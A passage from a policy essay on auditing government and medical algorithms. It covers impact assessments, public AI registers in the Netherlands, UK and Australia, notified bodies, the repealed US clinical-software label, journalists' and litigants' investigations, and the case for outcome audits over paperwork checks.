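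A month earlier, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) also called for improvements to the algorithm that Dutch customs officers use in export checks.

Auditors of public spending can encourage the use of algorithms as well as criticise it. In 2020 Britain's National Audit Office reported 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims for benefit advances, worth between £98 million and £147 million. According to Civil Service World, the DWP introduced its fraud model as part of its response. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the auditor later highlighted the risks of using machine learning on benefit claims. In *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026), the National Audit Office promises to support well-managed AI and challenge poor value for money. Outcome audits would serve both aims, because a department's accounts don't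 record a wrongful refusal as a loss.

### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is the deployer's own written prediction of the harm a system could do. As passed in 2024, Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to write one before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. They must describe who the system will affect, the specific risks to those people, how staff will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the national authority and put a summary in the EU's public database. The requirement is due to apply from December 2027 and won't cover most software that reads scans.

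Canada's federal departments already publish their answers to the questionnaire that sets a system's level. In one answer, the department states whether it has a documented process for testing its data for bias. A yes counts towards the 15% reduction in the risk score, whatever the tests find.

Both assessments make an agency think about harm early, when the design is still easy to change. The invented city might have listed seasonal workers as a group at risk. But it could find out that 40% of their refusals were wrong only after the system was running, so an agency should have to add measured error rates to its assessment after the first year.

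### How complete the public registers are

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. They named 433, of which only 5% were in the Dutch public register of algorithms used by government bodies. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal.

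The 5% figure overstates the failure, since many of the 433 systems were experiments or had ended, and about two-thirds mainly served internal processes. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* notes that not every AI system has to be in the register, although high-risk ones do. The auditor found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, which could keep those systems out of the register. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet accepted that registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

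Since February 2024, British departments have had to publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. In November 2025, a minister put the number of records at "over 36" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a later total of 125 and reports that the government met its target of publishing every record due from departments by the end of 2025.

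Meeting the target doesn't make the register complete, because the target covered only tools that the government had identified by March 2025 and left out the public bodies attached to each department. Nobody outside government can calculate what share of tools is missing without an independent count like the Dutch one.

A published record may also be uninformative or wrong. Australian agencies have had to publish AI transparency statements since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many as hard to find or not meaningful. Amsterdam's register entry for its abandoned welfare model still describes the model as better than staff. Britain's Government Digital Service, in *Working in the open* (March 2026), reported evaluating whether records increase public understanding and trust. The Service should also check whether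 the records are accurate, because inaccurate ones could also increase trust.

### Certificates and summaries for medical devices

In Europe, the closest thing to an independent audit of medical AI is the examination by a notified body. The notified body inspects the developer's quality system and technical file, returns for regular checks, and can suspend the certificate, which is more power than most auditors have. However, the developer chooses and pays the notified body, and the technical file stays confidential. European law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. Most diagnostic software is in a lower class, so a hospital has to ask the developer for the evidence.

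The FDA publishes a summary of each clearance but, as Lin and colleagues found, few of those for AI devices report performance by subgroup.

Accreditation examines the hospital rather than the product. The American College of Radiology launched a recognition programme called ARCH-AI in 2024. To take part, a radiology department needs a group that governs its AI, an inventory of its products, checks before use, and continued monitoring. These practices are useful, and an inventory at least lets a department find the affected product after a recall. But the requirements don't set a minimum accuracy, so a department could meet them while using software that performs badly on its patients, provided it had a procedure for detecting the poor performance.

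### The American label for clinical software

Many risk scores inside patient records never go through FDA review, but American hospitals had another source of information about them. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified record software have had to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists them by theme: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. Developers also had to manage each tool's risks.

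The federal office ONC has repealed both duties. The December 2025 proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule of October 2026 removed only 14, but still cut the AI label. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also no longer face certification audits of how they monitor drift. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

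ONC argues that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that producing them discouraged investment, and that safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. Clinicians probably did rarely open them, but that is mostly irrelevant because the committee that buys the software has time to read about training data, even if a nurse responding to a sepsis alert does not. Some public comments made this argument, and a large majority opposed the repeal. ONC's appeal to the FDA is also weak, because many of these tools fall outside the agency's review.

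Hospitals can still use their contracts to demand the same 31 facts, and to demand them again with each update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large health system will probably get them. A rural hospital has little bargaining power with a company that supplies hundreds of others, so state hospital associations should negotiate one standard clause for all their members.

### Journalists and litigants as auditors

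Outsiders have often found problems that official audits missed, but how much they could establish depended on the information they could get. In 2020 the Dutch news outlets Trouw and RTL Nieuws revealed that the tax authority had secretly kept blacklists of suspected fraudsters for two decades. The lists included unsubstantiated signals, and people could not find out why they were on them, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Being on a list also raised a parent's risk score in the childcare benefits system. The existence of the lists was enough to show that something was wrong, but measuring error rates takes more access. Lighthouse Reports could calculate error rates in Amsterdam, where city officials ran the journalists' tests on the full records, but not in Rotterdam, which withheld the outcomes of its investigations.

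The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, sued for records of WISeR, Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted payment checks. Nonalgorithmic summarises a batch released in October 2026. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers over late decisions, apparently inaccurate refusals and an unfinished website, but did not tell the public.

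In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This isn't the AI's error rate, because the AI may have passed doubtful cases to clinicians without recommending refusal. But the clinicians worked for companies that earn more when Medicare pays less, so they had no financial reason to be generous. The figures show that human review changed many results and that patients would have been worse off without it.

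A lawsuit is a slow and unreliable way to obtain such figures, as Foxglove found with the DWP. Medicare already had the Texas numbers and could have published them every month.

### Whether disclosure helps fraudsters

Agencies often reply that publishing details would teach criminals how to avoid detection. The worry is reasonable, given the suspected fraud that preceded the DWP's model. If a model flags claims that share a bank account, a gang that learns this will open more accounts.

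The argument that disclosure helps fraudsters holds for only some information. Exact thresholds and the weight of each input could help them, especially if the inputs are easy to change. The number of people flagged, the share of flags that were right, and the error rates for disabled and non-disabled claimants would not help them avoid detection. The agency can give the sensitive details to an auditor in confidence, much as EU law already lets a court inspect trade secrets. If some fraudsters do adapt, random checks of unflagged claims will reveal it.

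The risk of cheating does not justify keeping an eligibility formula secret. The formula determines what the law entitles a person to, and someone who learns that a need qualifies for more care and then reports that need truthfully is not cheating.

### Whether audits only certify paperwork

Critics have considerable evidence that audits reward documentation. A deployer can meet the requirements of Canada's questionnaire, a British transparency record and a radiology programme without showing that its decisions are right. A pass may even do harm, because an agency can cite it to dismiss complaints, as the hypothetical city could with two passes out of three.

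The argument for process audits is that they are cheap enough to cover hundreds of systems, and that outcome audits need the records that good procedures produce. An auditor can't recheck refusals if nobody kept the inputs. This is a fair reason to do process audits first, but cost is a poor reason to skip outcome audits. Reassessing 400 files at two hours each would take one person 800 hours, or about half a year. By comparison, UKAuthority reports that the DWP planned to spend around £70 million on advanced analytics over three years.

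An audit protects people when the auditor can see outcomes, is independent of the organisation it audits, publishes its findings, and can stop the system, but few bodies meet all four conditions.

| | Sees outcomes | Independent | Publishes findings | Can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands Court of Audit | Yes, if it chooses to test them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notified body | Those in the developer's file | Partly; the developer pays | No | Yes, by suspending the certificate |
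| Journalists and campaigners | Only what they can obtain | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act authorities, once the duties apply | Can demand documents and data | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

An auditor without the power to suspend a system depends on the agency it has criticised to act on its findings. When the Australian Ombudsman recommended letting officials replace wrong care decisions, the department only noted the recommendation. But access to outcome data matters more than the power to suspend, because an auditor who sees only documents may suspend a good system with poor paperwork and leave a harmful one running.

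Suspension also has drawbacks. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank withdrew an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An auditor should therefore be able to suspend part of a system. In the invented city, the software could keep approving heating allowances while staff decided the cases it would have refused. Deciding 2,000 such cases at 20 minutes each would take about 670 hours, but nobody would lose an allowance because of a late payroll file.
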